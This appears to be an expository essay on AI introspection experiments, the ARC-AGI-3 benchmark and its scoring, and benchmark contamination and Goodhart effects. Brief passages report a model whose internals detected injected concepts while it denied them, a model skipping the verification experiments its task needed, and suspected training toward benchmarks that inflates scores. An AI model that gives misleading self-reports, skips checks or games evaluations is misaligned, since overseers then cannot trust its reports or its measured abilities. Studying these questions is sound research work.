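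Lindsey requires a model's self-report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes through a route inside the model, and to come from some internal recognition of that state. The experiments give only indirect evidence of this recognition. Lindsey stresses that models' ability to report on their own states in this way is very unreliable, and doesn't try to settle whether they have subjective experience.

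### The 2026 replications

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, compared versions of one model at different stages of training. The figures for Lederman and Mahowald are the best for any layer of the network, and count only coherent answers:

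| Study | Model | Noticed the injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B with its tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

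The effect is real, then, and it isn't limited to Claude. But noticing an injection is evidently much easier than naming the injected concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. People can do this too, as when someone walks into a friend's living room, senses that it has changed, and wrongly guesses that the sofa is new.

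Lederman and Mahowald also found that an injection makes Qwen agree with strange claims. At one of the best settings for detection, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were below the detection rate at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect.

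Macar and colleagues traced how detection works in Gemma. Some components promote the answer "no" by default. Others respond to an injection by suppressing those components, so the model can answer "yes". Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In a second model, the ability to tell whether there was an injection first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

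### What does the model detect?

Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be detecting something odd without recognising it as a change to their own internal state. They added trials in which they left the model's internal numbers alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart.

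This is a good control, and it undercuts the idea that models recognise an injection as an injection. It doesn't show that they have no access to their internal states, and Singh and colleagues don't claim that it does. A model might detect a change in its internal state without knowing the cause, just as a person can know that their head hurts without knowing whether the cause is dehydration or a knock on the head.

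A bigger worry is that an injection may be too easy to notice. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues gave a model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its processing of one, and asked it to identify that sentence (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, 2026). The model picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers was right 99.1% of the time. Such a classifier was right 37.2% of the time even on an untrained network with random settings.

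The disturbance was four times the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so later stages could easily detect it. The model's report of it is a genuine report about its own state, but it isn't evidence that the model can explain why it prefers one thing to another, which is the kind of self-knowledge that would make its explanations trustworthy.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It presents a set of tests called Introspect-Bench and concludes that the leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond in various situations, although this ability doesn't carry over easily between tasks. The finding of privileged access is compatible with most of the criticism, because knowing how you would respond is different from knowing what produced the response.

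### Does talking about oneself count?

Fluent talk about oneself is very weak evidence of reflection. Language models are trained on many diaries, novels and therapy columns, so they could talk convincingly about an inner life whether or not they could observe anything inside themselves. Lindsey warns that even when Opus 4.1 correctly detected an injected thought, it may have invented further details, such as how intense the thought felt.

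A fluent denial is equally weak evidence. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept. Its internal numbers nevertheless showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Gemma also detected far more injections after Macar and colleagues removed its tendency to refuse. Developers train many models to deny having thoughts, and those models will do so whatever is happening inside them.

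People don't reliably explain their own choices either. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, and said they chose it because it was better made. The shoppers may still have had some self-knowledge, but their explanation didn't prove it.

A self-report is good evidence when it changes when, and only when, the state it describes changes. This is why the injection experiments, despite their problems, are better evidence than any number of conversations with a model about its feelings.

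### Changing one's own methods

The ability to change one's own methods has the least direct evidence. In several results that look relevant, somebody else made the change. Lindsey found that models writing an unrelated sentence could represent a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. That is a form of control, but the instruction came from outside. Similarly, Claude Opus 5.0 showed better habits when Jaffe and Sherburn made it think for longer, but the researchers had decided that it needed to.

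Models did worse when they had to manage their own work. Claude Fable 5.1 mostly skipped the repeat experiments that would have shown which results to trust, and the models in Apple's puzzle tests reasoned less as the puzzles became too hard for them. Reasoning less on harder puzzles suggests a problem with control, regardless of any gaps in knowledge.

A convincing example of reflection would be a model that detected by itself that its usual approach kept failing, switched to a better one, and used that one from the start the next time. Carrying the better approach over to the next time also requires lasting memory, or at least good notes.

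### Is reflection necessary, or just useful?

How much reflection adds depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a job has 20 steps that all have to go right. An agent gets 16 of them right 99.5% of the time, but the other four only 80% of the time. Checking a step raises it to 99.5%:

| Steps the agent checks | Chance of getting the whole job right |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Four at random | 46% |
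| The four doubtful ones | 90% |
| All 20 | 90% |

Knowing its own weak points roughly doubles the agent's chance of success if it can make only four checks, but doesn't help if it can check everything.

This helps to explain how Claude models can guess at so many facts they don't know and still contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, so neither the mathematician nor the model needs to know in advance which lines might be wrong. Programming is similar where there are good tests. A system could become very capable in such fields with little reflection of its own.

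Most jobs have no easy way to check every step. Before ordering the eggs, for example, the AI that ran the café in Stockholm had to recognise that it didn't know whether the café could cook them.

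## Tests that call on all three abilities, and what a high score would show

Most real jobs, such as running the café in Stockholm, need planning, world modelling and reflection together. A test that combines the three should therefore be closer to real work than three separate tests. But it could become another bounded game that a program can master without much general ability.

### Two kinds of validity

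Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. A maths exam in difficult English has poor construct validity for pupils still learning the language, because it partly tests their reading.

Predictive validity is how well test scores predict something outside the test. A driving test has it if people who pass with few faults later have fewer accidents.

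A measure can help predict an outcome without measuring the ability behind it. A driver's age, for example, helps insurers predict accidents, but age isn't driving skill. A program's skill at Go does little to predict how well it will perform on other tasks, and it measures little of the program's general intelligence.

### An unfamiliar game with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games are an attempt to measure efficiency in acquiring skill, which is how François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, defines intelligence. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the design.

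A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or an undo button and, in some games, click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so a player needs only basic ideas, for example that objects continue to exist and that things fall and bounce.

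One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A newcomer to a game like this has to do four things:

1. Explore. The player presses each key and watches what changes on the screen.
2. Model. From those changes, the player works out the rules, such as which cells block the way and how the patrols move.
3. Find the goal. The player guesses what winning might look like and tries it.
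4. Plan. The player looks for a safe route and changes it if something unexpected happens.

The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. In the game vc33, level 1 takes fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about 50.

The designers tried to rule out luck and repetition. They aimed for levels that random key presses would solve less than once in 10,000 tries, though random play solves the first level of one game once in 355 tries. They also treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate programs.

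Reflection isn't on the foundation's list of abilities, but the games test it indirectly, because a player has to notice when a theory about the rules is wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that failed to do this. They saw which action had caused a change but inferred the wrong general rule, mistook the game for a different one, or beat a level without learning how the game worked. Some could not give up a wrong idea.

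Still, a player that guessed the rules correctly at once would get full marks without reflecting. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) uses the same games to study reflection more directly. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and calls, so a model that improves its own harness is changing its methods.

### Scoring against people

If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, then

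level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth is worth 5/15. Suppose an AI matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

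The human figure comes from ten members of the public per game, and is roughly the median among those who completed the level. It was originally the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the standard depend too much on luck.

The comparison with people has some flaws:

- Only moves count, so an AI can reason for as long as it likes before each one.
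- The foundation paid people a bonus for finishing a game, but nothing for finishing it in few actions. Trying a key is often quicker than working out what it will do, so people probably made more moves than they needed to.
- When it launched the test, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100%. This means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that everybody did.
- The score ignores cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. People received about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished.

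### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best model at launch scored 0.37%. Under the revised scoring, the best launch score is 0.50%. Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize, including its *Results* page, with the standard scores from the foundation's 4 December announcement, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

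| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable's 97.7% probably came from a run with the memory features. The results page doesn't give the set-up for that score, but its figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those from runs with the features.

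In the standard set-up, a model starts each turn with only the notes it wrote. The memory features also preserve its hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condense long histories. These features affect the score more than the amount of reasoning does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with them and its reasoning effort set to "none", about 34 points more than at maximum effort without them.

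This is a problem of construct validity, because a low standard score may show that a model can't plan, or only that it takes poor notes. OpenAI had already complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks, but scored only 7.8% on these puzzle games. The low score therefore also had poor predictive validity, at least for mathematics.

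Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings available to every customer are fair but software made for the benchmark isn't. That seems right, since anyone using the model for real work could turn on the same settings.

With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. At least for games that wait for the player to move, the result is also evidence against the view of Togelius and colleagues that a language model will almost certainly fail at an unfamiliar game.

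In a separate run in which it could write and execute code, Astra began tu93 by writing a program to find routes through the maze. It then added rules for combat, a model of the patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is good evidence of planning and world modelling, and checking predictions is at least a simple form of reflection.

### A genre can be a bounded game too

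ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of the objection to Go. Nobody can play a hidden game millions of times before the test, and the score rewards learning from little experience. But the games all belong to one genre, with a grid, exact rules, a definite goal and a handful of controls. Developers can make as many similar games as they like, and training on enough of them can prepare a system for the whole genre, much as training on Go prepares it for a single game.

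The foundation thinks something like this happened to its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which used static puzzles about coloured grids. Developers could get a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, discard the wrong answers and train on the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' colour code correctly in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt didn't give the code or name the test.

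There are similar suspicions about scores on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as the previous record holder, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this fits training on the genre, though the results can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

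People can also build a system specifically for this genre of game. A small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen won a 2025 preview with three hidden games, scoring 12.58%. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. ARC Prize describes the company's entry at the halfway stage as a small language model that played by writing and running code. The foundation leaves systems built for the genre out of its official scores because it doesn't want to measure the intelligence of their engineers.

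Some of the difficulty may also be visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five of the games in short strings of text, and people's advantage in efficiency did not reappear. The foundation argues that seeing isn't the obstacle, because a harness hand-built by researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game. That shows the model could read the grid with help, but reading it may still have added to the difficulty. The same harness left the model at 0% on another game.

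A near-perfect score is good evidence that a model can learn small, unfamiliar worlds with exact rules. It is much weaker evidence that the model could handle the café, where the rules are vague and a mistake can take weeks to show. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence, and it describes the benchmark's scope as "tightly bounded".

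### Could a machine invent Go?

Demis Hassabis has suggested a test that is harder to train for. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he says that AI can play Go like a world champion, then asks, "But could a system invent Go?" He also asks whether a system could come up with relativity given only the information that Einstein had. Loukides (2017), in *Can AI create a new game?*, had earlier challenged researchers to build a program that invents a game as interesting as chess or Go.

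Relativity would be easier to score, because physicists know the answer. A tester could train a model only on text from before 1905 and see whether it arrived at the theory. However, there is much less text from that period, and a single later document in the training data could reveal the answer.

Loukides would reject tic-tac-toe as too dull and accept checkers or Othello, and most people would agree, but a test with no answer key needs a way to measure how interesting a game is. One candidate is depth, the number of skill levels a game has if players at each level beat those one level below in, say, 75% of games. Go has many levels, while tic-tac-toe has hardly any because everyone soon learns to force a draw. A computer could estimate the depth of a new game by training a program like AlphaZero on it and counting the levels the program passes through.

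A system could easily exploit that measure, though. For example, a contest to multiply 50-digit numbers mentally has plenty of depth, but hardly anyone would play it for fun.

A narrow program has already invented a decent game. In the late 2000s, the computer scientist Cameron Browne wrote Ludi, which recombined the rules of existing games, played the new games, and rated them on dozens of measures, such as how often the lead changed. One of them, Yavalath, in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses, later went on sale. Yavalath is not as good a game as Go, but it suggests that a program can invent a good game, as it can play one, without general intelligence.

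People would have to judge the machine's games. Testers could mix them with new games by human designers, hide who made which, and count how many players still chose each game a year later. This would test whether the machine is as good as a typical human designer, which is a sensible standard for human-level ability. Requiring a game as good as Go would set a far higher standard. Practically every human designer has failed to meet it, so we would learn almost nothing about a machine's general intelligence if it failed too.

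Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas.

### When a test becomes a target

A teacher who tests a class on 20 random words learns roughly how well the pupils can spell. If the pupils get the list a week earlier, they may all score 20, and the teacher learns only who studied the list. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

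AI companies compete for benchmark scores, so the law applies to them too. For example, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, which a model may have read about.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is harder to judge. It is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps private. When Epoch announced it in July 2025, the best score was about 5% (Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* put it at 6.25%). GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the test saturated.

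Part of the rise came from fixing errors in the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that Epoch's corrections across all tiers raised scores but left rankings broadly the same. A model can't get full marks when the answer key is wrong, so the scores from 2025 and September 2026 aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections can hardly explain most of a jump from 5% to 97.6%.

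OpenAI could have trained on some of the questions, because it paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch holds back the other 20, so a model that had learned the answers should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those held back, though the difference could be chance. Of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro had solved earlier, five were among those held back, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

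Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed only about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the hidden ones too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by Vellum, and Anthropic didn't fund the test. Memorised answers are therefore a poor explanation for these scores.

Training on similar problems is much harder to rule out, because the hidden problems are of the same kind as the visible ones. It is also a less serious objection. Mathematics students practise on old exam questions too, and they mostly learn mathematics by doing so. Practice counts against the score only if it doesn't improve performance beyond the test, which can be checked with other kinds of problems.

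But a system that saturates one test may still fail on harder problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 open problems of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős liked to pose. They gave each AI system $300 of computing per problem and accepted only computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four systems solved none. So 97.6% on Tier 4 was a poor guide to the score on this test. The 3% isn't evidence that Astra is weak at mathematics, since every human who had tried these problems had failed too. But it corrects the impression left by news of successes, because companies seldom announce the problems their models fail to solve.

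Real ability therefore explains most of the rise on Tier 4, though corrections also contributed, as did, probably, practice on similar material. The evidence that ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect real ability is weaker, because puzzle games have nothing like the Riemann hypothesis to confirm the scores independently.

### What one score says about other abilities

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They found a strong general factor, a single number for each model that accounts for much of the variation in scores. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people for over a century. Larger models had higher general scores, with diminishing returns.

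Epoch AI has also found that benchmark scores correlate well even between different fields. Without that correlation, it would make little sense for Epoch AI to follow the leading models with one number, as it does with its Capabilities Index. In an analysis for Epoch, Greg Burnham found a second, smaller pattern that this number misses. He called it "Claudiness" because Claude models were strong at agent work but weaker at vision and mathematics than their general level suggested.

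With scores in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction of one from another is

predicted score on test B = r × score on test A

where r is the correlation. If r is 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average on A should be about 1.6 above average on B. The typical error of that prediction is √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, so individual models will still spring surprises.

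A narrow test score predicts other abilities only in systems similar to those in which the two were found to be correlated. A narrow score can therefore be strong evidence of what else a language model can do, but it reveals almost nothing about AlphaGo's other abilities. Language models learn from broadly similar material by broadly similar methods, so whatever makes one better at mathematics has usually made it better at other things too, whereas AlphaGo's training improved only its Go.

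The prediction can also fail for a language model whose developers have trained it heavily on the subject of one test, such as chess.

The correlations between scores don't prove that a single ability, something like general intelligence, underlies them all. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many separate abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 independent abilities and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests then share 60 × 60 / 100 = 36 abilities on average, and their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, although no general ability exists.

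Time and money can also produce correlations. Among children aged 2 to 16, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer language models are better at nearly everything because their developers have spent more on nearly everything. Among models of the same age and size, the correlations could be much weaker. Many of the models in studies like Ilić and Gignac's are also variants of a few common ancestors, so 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would.

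Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have already learned. To help separate the two, researchers could train a model further on one kind of task, such as unfamiliar puzzle games, and then measure it on unrelated ones, such as managing a budget. The budget score should improve if the training strengthened something general, but hardly change if several separate abilities had merely improved together.
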